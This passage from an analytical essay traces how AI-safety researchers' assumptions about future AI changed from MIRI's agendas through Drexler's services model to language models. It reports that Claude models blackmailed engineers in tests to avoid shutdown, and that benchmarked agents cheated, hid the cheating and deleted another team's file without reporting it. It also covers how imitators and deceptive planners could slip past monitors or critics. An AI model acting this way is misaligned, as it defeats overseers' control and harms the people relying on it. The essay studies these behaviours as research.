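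The reviewers said little about the other two premises. One adviser mentioned what might go wrong if an AI's values referred to atoms and the AI learned that atoms weren't fundamental, but didn't ask whether the AI's values would be a separate part of it. Nobody named the assumption that an AI starts without human knowledge, even though Dewey's favourite alternative didn't rely on it.

MIRI had started to study a different kind of AI before the review ended. In May 2016, four months before the first grant, MIRI (2016) announced a second agenda, on what would happen if methods like those of current machine learning led to AGI. It cited recent progress in deep learning as the reason and assigned half of its research team to the work. It described its general research as "agnostic" about whether future AI would resemble machine learning.

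Jessica Taylor listed the new agenda's assumptions in a talk, which she wrote up as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017). The assumptions were that future AI would probably resemble more powerful versions of existing systems, that AGI might arrive within a couple of decades, and that it was worth learning how to build AI that carries out limited tasks. She wasn't confident that all three were true. She pictured future AI by imagining current systems getting higher scores, which is almost the reverse of starting with an ideal agent and removing computing power.

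One of the agenda's eight problems was how to train a system to imitate people safely at tasks such as answering questions in ordinary language. A common method used a second network to tell the imitator's work from a human's. Taylor pointed out that the imitator could then do very inhuman things, as long as they were too subtle for the second network to detect. Such an imitator is far closer to a chatbot than anything in the five reviewed results.

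Another problem was how a system could detect that its training had left a question open. Suppose three models all fit the pictures a system has seen, but they give probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3 that a new picture shows a cat. If the system tolerates disagreements of only up to 0.1, it should ask a person instead of guessing. The method's guarantee holds only if the true model is among those the system considers. Taylor warned that this condition was unrealistic, because the universe is too big to fit in any system's hypotheses. Emmy, the agent who lives inside her world, has the same difficulty.

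The new agenda still assumed a separate goal. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) named "specifying the right kind of objective functions" as one of two main obstacles. In her talk, Taylor also applied the old argument about AIXI's reward button to a robot that people reward for making sandwiches.

Progress on the machine learning agenda was slow. In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), Soares scored each research area from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress). Most of the agenda fell under two areas, error tolerance and value specification. For 2016, he had predicted a 3 for both, but they received a 1 and a 2, while logical uncertainty received a 5. For 2017, he predicted a 1 for both, counting only public work.

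Yet MIRI's staff had come to think that AGI might arrive sooner and was more likely to resemble existing machine learning than they had previously believed. They planned to hire engineers to test safety ideas in code and to explore some new research directions. They would keep the exploratory work private until at least late 2017, partly to avoid speeding up AGI, so outsiders could not review its assumptions as they had those of the five results.

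## Lists and maps of assumptions, 2018 to 2022

MIRI kept some of its newest research private from 2017, but other people had begun to ask publicly what assumptions the case for AI risk relied on. Between 2018 and 2022, a conference talk, a long report, a diagram and an academic paper each set out some of the field's assumptions. The first three appeared before OpenAI introduced the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and the paper appeared afterwards.

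### A slot for the goal

Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, asked effective altruists in London how good their reasons were for worrying about AI. He worked at FHI, though not as a technical researcher. He had gone back to the published arguments that an AI accident might derail civilization and found very few, mostly in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays. Some of the technical researchers he had talked to shared his doubts.

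Most of the arguments involved a similar scenario, in which a single AI suddenly becomes far more capable than anything else. Researchers then give it a goal that turns out to be too simple, and it pursues that goal in ways they never intended. In Garfinkel's version, the owner of a paperclip factory receives a superintelligent AI, writes "maximize paperclip production" on a note and puts it in a slot in the AI.

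Garfinkel doubted that a single system would make such a jump. He also noted that the story reverses the usual order of machine learning, in which developers first specify a goal or a way of giving feedback, and the system then becomes capable under that direction. He questioned why human preferences should be so hard for a machine to follow just because nobody can state them precisely. People had trained machines to recognize faces and fly helicopters, though nobody can state precisely how to do either.

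He offered these contrasts as reasons for doubt, without a rival account of what advanced AI would be like. He still thought AI safety was a better field to work in than most. When someone asked how to do similar research, he suggested asking people who worried about AI which reasons had convinced them. He had started doing this and was hearing quite varied reasons, many of them unpublished. His list, drawn mainly from published work, could therefore have missed assumptions that mattered to the people doing the research.

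*Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"* called the lack of good critics perhaps Garfinkel's most important point. Machine learning experts such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thought the arguments were so plainly wrong that they saw no reason to answer them at length. So the people who knew most about how developers trained AI were not writing down where the arguments differed from actual practice.

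### Drexler's services

Drexler offered a rival account in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He wrote it largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers, as a series of Google Docs that he shared between December 2016 and November 2018. He did not survey anyone and made little effort to credit ideas to particular people.

One passage lists five assumptions that it describes as common, though far from universal, and tacitly biological. These assumptions are that advanced AI systems will exist as individuals, learn from their own experience, develop by modifying themselves, exist continuously, and pursue goals in the wider world. The passage pairs each with an alternative from ordinary software. An AI could be a system of components, learn from data pooled from many sources, and be built and updated by developers. Copies could run only when needed, and each could perform a specific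 task.

He called the result comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program. Suppose an engineer wants a lighter aircraft part. One service interprets her request and asks her questions. Several others propose designs, and still others look for faults in them. She chooses a design, and a testing service checks it. Each service stops when its task is done, and none has the goal of making aircraft lighter in general.

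A collection of AI services is generally intelligent if it includes the service of developing new services. For example, if no available service can test a new part, a development service builds and trains one that can. Drexler (2019) summarized this in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a January 2019 workshop: "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI". Services could also speed up AI progress by automating more and more of AI research, without any single system needing to rewrite itself.

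Drexler separated learning from doing. Self-driving cars, for example, send what they record to a central developer, which trains a better driving program, tests it and distributes it to all of them. N cars gather a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time one car would need, and each bears 1/N of the training cost, so a car that learned only from its own trips could not compete. The program also doesn't need to change between updates, so people can test a fixed version before they rely on it.

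Drexler argued for safety using Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. Researchers usually cited it to show that a brilliant machine could have a terrible goal. Drexler pointed out that the goal could equally be to translate one sentence. Gathering resources or resisting shutdown would not improve the translation, and developers optimizing the system for speed and cost would tend to remove any planning for either as waste.

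Drexler also expected services to check one another. A system that proposes a plan might deceive people, but many different critics could examine the plan, and any one of them could expose the deception. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten critics would miss or conceal a deception half the time. If their failures were independent, the deception would get past all ten about once in a thousand tries, but if they were copies that failed in the same cases, it would get past them half the time. Drexler knew that the method depended on diversity, and he recommended giving critics different information, histories and objectives, and no memory of earlier cases.

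He did not think any of this made AI safe. Services could help malicious people, or help someone build the kind of agent that worried Bostrom. He thought people probably would build one unless others prevented it. Interacting services might also amount to an agent that nobody had intended. He wanted research on agents to continue, partly to learn when that could happen.

Much of this resembles the way companies now develop and sell AI. They train a language model centrally on pooled data, test it, release a fixed version, and run many copies on demand. AI systems help to develop their successors without rewriting themselves. But Drexler expected broad ability to come from combining specialized systems. He found it implausible that training a single system by reinforcement learning would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving. A single language model now converses,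 translates, summarizes and writes software, and developers fit it to a particular job with instructions or extra training. Most of the limits on what it does in that job restrict how it is used, and the same model can do much more if someone removes them. Drexler also saw little practical reason to build general agents, but developers have been building them.

### In defence of the agent

Richard Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, published a detailed reply within weeks, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He agreed that services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he objected that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

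He argued that many tasks don't divide into parts that people can name. To write his reply, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on everything else he knew. He couldn't see how one service would understand an idea and pass it to another that wrote essays. A machine might well have modules, but if people had to understand what each one did, it would perform worse than a machine that had learned its own organization. On much simpler tasks, training a whole system at once already worked better than dividing the work by hand.

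Ngo also doubted that AI services would remain separate. Once a chief executive can't improve on the advice or work of her company's AI systems, the company has no reason to keep her. It might then join those systems together and tell them to maximize shareholder value. (Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.) Even without such a merger, some service would have to coordinate the others over long periods, which would require a broad understanding of the world. If that service had its own goals, it could use the others to pursue them.

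Ngo argued last, and with less confidence, that technical researchers should concentrate on agents even if services came first. He argued that unified agents would eventually overtake services and were much more likely to cause a catastrophe. A large risk is also easier to reduce by a given amount. Cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths removes only 4.5. This is a good reason to work on agents for someone who already believes they are the larger risk, but it doesn't show that they are.

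Ngo was right that a system which learns its own internal organization would outperform a set of parts people had laid out in advance, but he was less successful in predicting where such a system would come from. He noted that many researchers expected to train agents by letting them act in simulated worlds, and thought it plausible that a system trained on court documents would learn to imitate lawyers without understanding the law as people do. Neither he nor Drexler suggested that the broadest system would come from training on text in general.

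### A diagram of disagreements

In August 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, whose argument about utility functions had appeared the year before, published *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*. It maps arguments of this kind in a diagram, with notes on 15 hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a question, such as whether a unitary, goal-directed agent with unbounded goals is the best model of the first AGI ("Agentive AGI?"). Arrows from the possible answers lead to other questions, ways that AI might go wrong, and approaches to safety.

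Readers who answer yes to that question have more reason to fear a catastrophic failure that nobody could recognize in advance, and so to want something close to mathematical proof that an AI is safe. If they answer no, perhaps because they expect Drexler's services, they have more reason to rely on noticing and correcting problems along the way. Other questions are whether modular systems outperform integrated ones, and whether existing machine learning methods can reach AGI without fundamental changes.

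Cottier and Shah also included "convergent rationality", the idea that any sufficiently capable AI will end up choosing its actions by their consequences. They called it an important and commonly held assumption, but as far as they knew it had only recently been named. David Krueger, who had joined the 2015 discussion of MIRI's method, had given it a name. Omohundro had already argued for something similar in 2007.

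The two of them chose the hypotheses from recent discussions that interested them. They later described two criteria. An idea had to be closely relevant to AI systems working against humans, and someone had to have explained it well enough for them to find it plausible. Eight people commented on drafts, including Drexler, Garfinkel, Ngo and Daniel Dewey, who had assessed MIRI's research for Open Philanthropy. The group was good for finding disagreements because its members had argued different sides of several of them.

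Cottier and Shah's map was less useful for finding assumptions that AI safety researchers shared. They wanted hypotheses that were both important and controversial, and they deliberately left out premises that seemed uncontroversial among these researchers. One of their examples was the complexity of value, the claim that describing what people want takes a great deal of information. A machine might get that information from human writing, so the claim does not imply that an AI starts without human knowledge. But because the map left out the whole subject, it had no box for the question of where the information would come from.

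### Four arguments for one agenda

In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) examined only highly reliable agent design, the part of MIRI's agenda that Open Philanthropy had reviewed. They read published papers and forum discussions, consulted people who had taken positions on it, and found that its supporters and critics disagreed even about how it was supposed to make AI safer. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, Shah, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth commented on both the draft and the 2020 blog post it grew from.

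They sorted the case for the research into four arguments:

- Incidental utility: the research is of some use to AI safety, whether or not it should be a priority.
- Deconfusion: people must become less confused about ideas such as agency before they can align advanced AI, even if they never arrive at a precise theory.
- Precise specification: a precise theory of rationality would let people build an AI that they understand from the ground up.
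- Prediction: a precise theory would let people predict roughly how any AI will act, however its developers built it.

The difference between specification and prediction is easy to miss, so Rice and Manheim wrote it in logic. Let P(x) mean that people can understand and predict the behaviour of the advanced AI system x well enough to be satisfied with it. Precise specification then aims at

∃x P(x), "there is at least one such system",

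while prediction aims at

∀x P(x), "every system is like this".

Someone who wants only the first can choose how to build x, while someone who wants the second has to cope with whatever other people build, including neural networks that nobody understands. In Rice and Manheim's reading, critics such as Dewey seemed to attribute the prediction argument to MIRI, but no MIRI researcher appeared to have made it. The only defender they found was Wentworth. MIRI's staff had mostly argued for deconfusion. That focus helps explain Soares's 2015 claim that the research would be useful whatever an AI's architecture, since clearer ideas might help people work on many kinds of system even if they can't predict what any of them will do.

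Critics answered that clearer ideas were too far removed from a working AI. Shah doubted that theories of rationality would ever be precise enough to support several further levels of theory and engineering. A plan that depends on three such levels, each with an independent 80% chance of holding, has only about a 51% chance of holding. Paul Christiano suspected that good reasoning is "messy" in its details, which would rule out an elegant theory of it.

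Rice and Manheim summarized the case as a logical formula, in which the agenda is promising if AI safety matters, safety research on machine learning is not promising, and at least one of the last three arguments succeeds. The formula makes clear who disagrees with whom, but it leaves the question of what future AI will be like mostly implicit in the condition that a theory "can be used to help align AGI". The paper contains no rival account of AI. Although it appeared two years after GPT-3, it discusses machine learning only in general terms, as a source of systems that people can't interpret.

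### The documents and the five premises

In the table, "listed" means that a document states the premise or directly questions it, and "with an alternative" means that the document also describes what AI might be like if the premise were false.

| Document | Separate goal | Ability from search | Clean boundary | No human knowledge at the start | Specified design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel, 2018 | Listed with an alternative | Absent | Absent | Absent | Listed with an alternative |
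| Drexler, 2019 | Listed with an alternative | Listed with an alternative | Absent | Listed with an alternative | Listed with an alternative |
| Cottier and Shah, 2019 | Absent | Listed with an alternative | Listed | Absent | Listed with an alternative |
| Rice and Manheim, 2022 | Absent | Absent | Listed with an alternative | Absent | Listed with an alternative |

Some of these marks are generous. Cottier and Shah mention the boundary only when they note that critics find existing ideas of agency unclear, particularly for agents embedded in their world. Drexler expected developers to train an AI's components but design how they fit together, so he gave up only part of the fifth premise. He has no mark for the boundary because his services depend on one. His standard example is a translator, a function that takes in text and returns text.

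Garfinkel's mark for the separate goal needs a qualification. His paperclip machine has a goal that someone could literally take out and replace. In his alternative, developers choose the goal or feedback before the system becomes capable. This corrects the order of events in the old picture, but it doesn't show that the finished system has no separate goal, because the rule that scores a system during training is also a separate piece of code that an engineer can read and edit. That conclusion also needs Drexler's point that rewards are signals for adjusting a system during training, and the trained system runs without them. The trained system may have learned to pursue what the rewards measured, or something else, or nothing that anyone would call a goal. Garfinkel left open what training would produce in place of a replaceable goal.

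Drexler's mark for human knowledge is the only one in its column. The item on his list closest to this is the assumption that an AI learns from its own experience, and his alternative included learning from text. He described a Google translation system that handled 12 language pairs with a single network of 278 million parameters. Sentences with the same meaning produced similar patterns of activity in the network, whatever their language. He concluded that a translator could learn an unlimited amount about the world from text and still only translate.

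In a section on human approval, Drexler proposed training a system on news, history, fiction, law and philosophy to predict which actions people would approve of. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, had remarked that almost everything ever written is about people doing things and other people having opinions about it. Other AI systems could consult the predictor before acting. It could predict, for example, that people would object to being turned into paperclips, without anyone having to define human values first.

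Before GPT-3, a researcher at FHI had questioned the idea that an AI starts without human knowledge. He had also worked out a use for an AI that starts with it, as a component that would advise other systems. He did not ask whether learning to predict human writing might also produce most of the other abilities.

### Effects on research

The clearest sign of influence is a change in how people argued. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) tried to answer objections and reframings from Drexler, Garfinkel, Shah and others, and to avoid relying on models of "utility function maximization". He also mentioned the rise of machine learning since the early work, which would have been a reason to revise the argument even without these critics. He kept the conclusion that advanced AI might seek power but looked for a better argument for it.

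Ngo (2019) responded in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* by asking that each research agenda state which problem it addressed and what assumptions it needed to succeed. Rice and Manheim later did much of this for one agenda, but they were describing other people's research after the fact.

It is harder to find anyone who changed projects because of these documents. Rice and Manheim mention that Wei Dai gave up decision theory partly because it might speed up AI more than it helped safety. But Dai had said so by 2012, and that reason did not concern whether future AI would resemble an ideal agent. In October 2021 a reader of Cottier and Shah's diagram tried to rebuild it in software that could calculate with probabilities, and found that some obvious arrows were missing, such as one from machine learning reaching AGI to a world with many powerful AIs. The reader asked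 whether the diagram was still relevant to anyone's thinking or plans. The diagram had some successors, and a larger project to model the risks of advanced AI linked to it that year.

The documents also came from a small circle of people. Drexler, Garfinkel and Ngo commented on the diagram, which Shah co-wrote. Shah also commented on Rice and Manheim's paper, and Ngo commented on the blog post it was based on. Agreement among the documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four separate inquiries would have been.

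Garfinkel returned to the subject in July 2020, in a long interview that Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. Answering readers afterwards in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, he attributed part of the change in the community's views to new criticisms and better versions of old ones. A 2018 post by Christiano arguing against a sudden jump in AI's abilities seemed to him to have been especially influential. He could see no clear reason why someone couldn't have written it in the mid-2000s. He felt that something had gone wrong in how the community formed its beliefs, but he wasn't sure what.

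## What language models showed about each premise

OpenAI had introduced GPT-3 a few weeks before Garfinkel's interview. Readers of the alignment literature looked for a goal, a utility function or some wish to escape from a box, but found a huge network that predicted text. Two well-known attempts to explain the mismatch appeared in 2022. The essay "Simulators" addressed what kind of thing a text predictor is, and Alex Turner asked what rewards do to a network during training.

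### Agent, oracle or tool

A writer known as Janus posted "Simulators" in September 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. *Janus Simulators*, an Astral Codex Ten article, describes the kinds of AI that alignment researchers had spent the 2010s comparing. An agent pursues a goal without further instructions, a genie carries out an order and waits for the next one, and an oracle answers questions. Janus argued that a language model is none of these, and that Karnofsky's term "tool" does not fit either.

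A text predictor has no goal that carries over from one text to the next. If a story is about a smuggler, the network predicts the smuggler's plans, and if the story turns to the police, it predicts how they catch him. An oracle should give true answers, but a predictor's training favours the answer that the writer of the text would have given, which may be wrong. A tool in Karnofsky's sense finds the best way to meet a request, but GPT-3's training optimised only its predictions. People can get GPT-3 to behave like an agent, an oracle or a tool by writing the right opening, because human writing contains planners, experts and assistants.

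The scoring rule used in pretraining shows how far this is from maximizing. If the network gives probability q to the word that actually comes next, its penalty is −ln q. Suppose that after a certain question, 70% of writers say yes and 30% say no. A network that gives "yes" a probability of q has an average penalty of

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

Suppose 70% of people answer yes to a question and a network is trained to predict their answers. If the network assigns probability q to yes, its expected log loss is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). This is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is about 0.61, and rises to about 1.39 at q = 0.99. The network therefore minimizes its loss by matching the proportion of people who say yes, whereas an agent that earned a point for each correct guess would say yes every time.

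Pretraining also scores a network only on how well it predicts text that already exists, so the network would gain nothing in training by making future texts easier to predict. This is a strong reason to doubt that pretraining alone produces an AI that schemes to improve its predictions, but it doesn't rule out later training producing one.

Janus called the network a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. Janus compared the network to the laws of physics, which don't want anything even though they govern people who do. Earlier researchers had tended to treat the trained system and the agent whose behaviour people see as the same thing. According to Janus, nobody had asserted this, but it felt natural to people who thought in terms of agents.

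The distinction between a network and the planner it simulates is only partly reassuring. A simulated planner can still write a harmful plan, and someone can carry it out, whether or not the network has a preference about the outcome.

### Knowing what people value

A network that can imitate so many people must encode a lot of information about them. Language models plainly start with human knowledge, but researchers disagree about how much this changes the case for worrying.

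In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 was evidence that alignment is easier than MIRI's researchers had thought. He reasoned that an AI's understanding of human values is of little use by itself, because the AI might keep quiet or lie about them. An AI is much more useful if people can describe an outcome to it and get back a sensible judgement of how good it is. Barnett thought GPT-4 could already do this almost as well as an average person, though he did not claim that it cared about good outcomes.

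He found several early texts in which MIRI's researchers seemed to expect that such a judge would be hard to build. In Yudkowsky's "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007), someone wishes for his mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. Yudkowsky wrote that the judgements in a human brain have a finite complexity, but that this "does not make it small". Soares wrote in a 2016 paper, "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." In a 2017 talk, he described the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI.

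Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger replied that the hard part had always been getting an AI to care. Early texts support them. MIRI's technical agenda had warned that an AI might be clever enough to work out what its makers intended and still not pursue it, unless they deliberately built it to. Its example was that people who learn what natural selection "intended" sex for do not give up contraception. In an essay called "The genie knows but doesn't care", Bensinger had written that the programmers' poor understanding of value would go on shaping a superintelligence "long after it's become smart enough to fully understand our values".

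Both sets of quotations are consistent with the same sequence of events. Programmers write a goal for an AI that does not yet understand people, and by the time it is clever enough to understand them, it is already pursuing that goal. Barnett read Bensinger's essay this way. The essay's genie ignores what the programmers meant because it cares too much about what they wrote.

Language models reversed this order because they could discuss ethics sensibly well before they could do science as well as people. Developers can therefore use that ability while they are still deciding what to train for. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted this and called it an update to some of their models. In 2010 Yudkowsky had replied "Well said" to a commenter who thought controlling Earth's destiny was only "modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". On that view, people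 with an AI that understood language would have had almost no time to use it for safety.

Soares conceded less. He agreed that language models would not be subject to one possible argument for danger, that people would be completely foreign to "a mathematically simple seed AI" that had developed with little exposure to them. But he did not particularly remember anyone making that argument, and he remembered people saying that of course an AI could read Wikipedia, watch some humans and work out what they valued.

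Barnett is right that one part of the problem turned out to be easier than these texts suggest, though, as his critics say, a model that judges outcomes well may not act on its judgements. How useful those judgements are also depends on how people use them. Suppose one plan in every million is a terrible one that the model rates as excellent. Someone who asks about a thousand ordinary plans will probably never notice. A program that searches a billion plans for the highest score will come across about a thousand of these mistakes and may well choose one. (The numbers are invented, but early LessWrong writers discussed the problem at length under the name "edge instantiation".) So Barnett's evidence is most reassuring if powerful AI does not search for plans in this way.

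A year later, Barnett said he had been careless with his wording and restated his main point. Around 2015, many people on LessWrong expected an AI to follow its stated goal to the letter, with disastrous results, but language models usually do what the user meant. This version is easier to defend because it is about how the models behave and does not depend on what Yudkowsky believed in 2007.

### What training leaves in place of a goal

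Reinforcement learning seemed to offer a simple account of what a trained AI would care about, which was reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that this confuses something trainers use with something the trained system wants. He was mainly discussing methods that adjust a network's behaviour directly. In the simplest of them, the adjustment after an action is

Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(action)

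Here θ stands for the network's connection strengths, α is the step size, R is the reward, and π(action) is the probability the network gave to the action it took. ∇ marks the direction of change in θ that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest.

A simple robot might have a single adjustable number, z, and put a piece of trash in the can with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At z = 0 the probability is 50%, and the slope of its logarithm is 0.5. If the robot puts the trash away and gets a reward of 1, and α is also 1, then z rises to 0.5 and the probability rises to about 62%. The reward sets the size of the change, and the calculation doesn't require the robot to know that rewards exist.

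Turner compared reward to a chisel that shapes habits of thought. If a robot is attending to trash when it receives rewards, training strengthens its ways of noticing and moving trash. If it later discovers a button that produces the reward, pressing it would train the robot to press buttons and leave the trash on the floor. A robot that had come to care about moving trash would therefore have a reason not to press the button.

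Turner argued that training selects equally for seeking reward and for seeking anything that always accompanies it. This was a reply to the objection that training selects for whatever gets the most reward. If a robot is rewarded for reaching a goal that is also the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects just as much as seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes but did not produce people who care mainly about doing so.

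MIRI drew the same lesson from contraception. It counts against the prediction that a trained AI will seize its reward button, but it doesn't imply that the AI will care about what its trainers wanted. Turner accepted that AIXI would kill its users and take control of its reward, but he thought this had no practical relevance to alignment because he knew of no real trained system that becomes more like AIXI as it improves. The founders of AIXI Labs disagree, at least about systems that plan over long periods.

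Turner acknowledged limits to his argument. Some people care a good deal about pleasure for its own sake, and he had not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model, which is how developers now use it. In 2023 he added a note restricting the essay to methods like the one above. A forum question, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, records Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Clear examples are programs that choose actions by predicting future reward, such as the small version of AIXI that learned Pacman.

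If a language model's goal were a separate part, its developers could correct the model by editing that part. Anthropic instead tried to correct its Claude models through training. In tests with fictional scenarios, earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop this and also improve behaviour in other situations.

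Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted temptations similar to those in three tests of misbehaviour. Its average rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and adding more of these examples lowered it to about 1%. In another set of conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave thoughtful advice. Training on this set worked as well as training on the largest collection of refusals, with one twenty-eighth as much text, even though Claude never faced a dilemma of its own in these conversations.

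In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on both fiction about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Improvements of this kind lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Claude also behaved worse in the tests when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Kutasov and colleagues favour the explanation that the model treats the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and falls back on the expectations about AIs that it learned from its training text. This explanation is very close to Janus's picture, and it is hard to reconcile with a single goal, stored in one place, that controls everything the system does.

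In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) place blackmail at one end of a range that includes ultimatums, sanctions and unequal treaties. All of these are common in human writing, so a model can produce blackmail without having any alien goal. They also expect training to be an unreliable way to suppress such behaviour, because it leaves the learned patterns in place. Their argument is interpretive, but experiments showing the effects of names and stories give it some support.

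Training on scenarios close to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later Claude models in situations very different from the test. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that good behaviour taught on scenarios like the test's "might not generalize well" to unfamiliar ones.

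A system with many habits tied to particular situations would probably give patchy results, but a model with a hidden goal could too if it had merely learned to pass a certain test. Poor generalization alone therefore cannot show whether a model has habits or a hidden goal. The effect of a different name favours habits. Mazeika and colleagues found fairly consistent utilities, which favours goals, but only for choices between written descriptions.

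Developers can train a network to have separate parts. Anthropic describes a method that confines hazardous knowledge to modules that developers can switch off. A similar module for goals is possible in principle, but developers shaped Claude's values with examples, documents and stories.

### Designs that nobody wrote

The blackmail research also bears on the premise that engineers specify an AI's design. Anthropic had to run experiments to find out why its model behaved as it did. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether the safety training had accidentally encouraged blackmail, whether the behaviour had spread from another part of training, or whether the safety training had left a gap. They concluded that a gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, while the tests put Claude in charge of tools such as email.

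Developers still specify a lot, including the network's form, the text it learns from and the rules for scoring its answers. Anthropic has also written a constitution describing the character it wants Claude to have. But the constitution takes effect through training, and developers have to measure the result. In making the advice conversations, for example, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers left out that step, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written of the whole field that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work".

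Soares would have taken this as a reason to build AI another way, provided trained systems really are very hard to align. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which an Anthropic researcher adapted from an internal document, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but alignment itself as unsolved. Both judgements can be true because the good behaviour of current models is only indirect evidence about systems much more capable than their overseers.

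### Rewards, long tasks and the return of the agent

Most of the evidence against the agent picture comes from models that learned mainly by imitation. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) accepts that language models don't look like maximizers of any kind, but warns that newer ones may move back towards that picture. Developers now train them to reason at length and reward them for correct answers in subjects such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. The method resembles the one behind AlphaZero, a game-playing program that found strategies no human had taught it. Unlike imitation, which favours human ways of reaching an answer, this training reinforces any method that gets the answer right.

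For the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR rates each task by how long it takes a person. Its original chart showed the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The updated chart adds far longer and more open-ended tasks and shows some abilities still improving exponentially.

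Long tasks are hard to finish by producing one plausible step after another. If a task has 100 steps and a system gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the task only about 37% of the time unless it notices and fixes its mistakes. A system that succeeds has to keep comparing its work with the result someone asked for. Making this comparison is part of being an agent in the old models, but it doesn't show that the system has a goal that outlasts the task, or that it works by listing possible actions and predicting the result of each.

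The gains have been uneven, and the pattern suggests that training on results is an important cause of them. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff asked models to invent evaluations and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to use on such work because nobody can quickly check the result.

In ordinary work, agents still often fail at tasks that would take a person only a few hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures like these to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in messy real settings. But in March OpenAI's figures were 23% and 13%, so its agents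 are also improving quickly at real work.

### What cheating shows about goals

If rewards for results are making language models more like the old agents, we might expect them to cheat, as Omohundro's chess robot did when it increased its own count of wins. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that five leading models all cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

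The security company Gray Swan published a broader comparison in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a line it should respect. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it.

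Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These rates are good evidence that training on results can produce agents that satisfy a task's literal requirements while defeating its purpose, as early alignment researchers warned. They are also evidence that highly capable models do not necessarily cheat heavily, since Astra and Fable 5.2 are among the most capable and rarely cheat.

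They are much weaker evidence about what a model is trying to achieve. An average of 4% could mean that a model cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario, which would suggest a weak general tendency, or that it always cheats in one scenario out of 25 and never in the others, which would suggest a specific bad habit. A single act of cheating doesn't reveal its cause either. The agent that deleted the file may have been pursuing a high score, repeating a shortcut that had worked in training, or failing to consider the other team.

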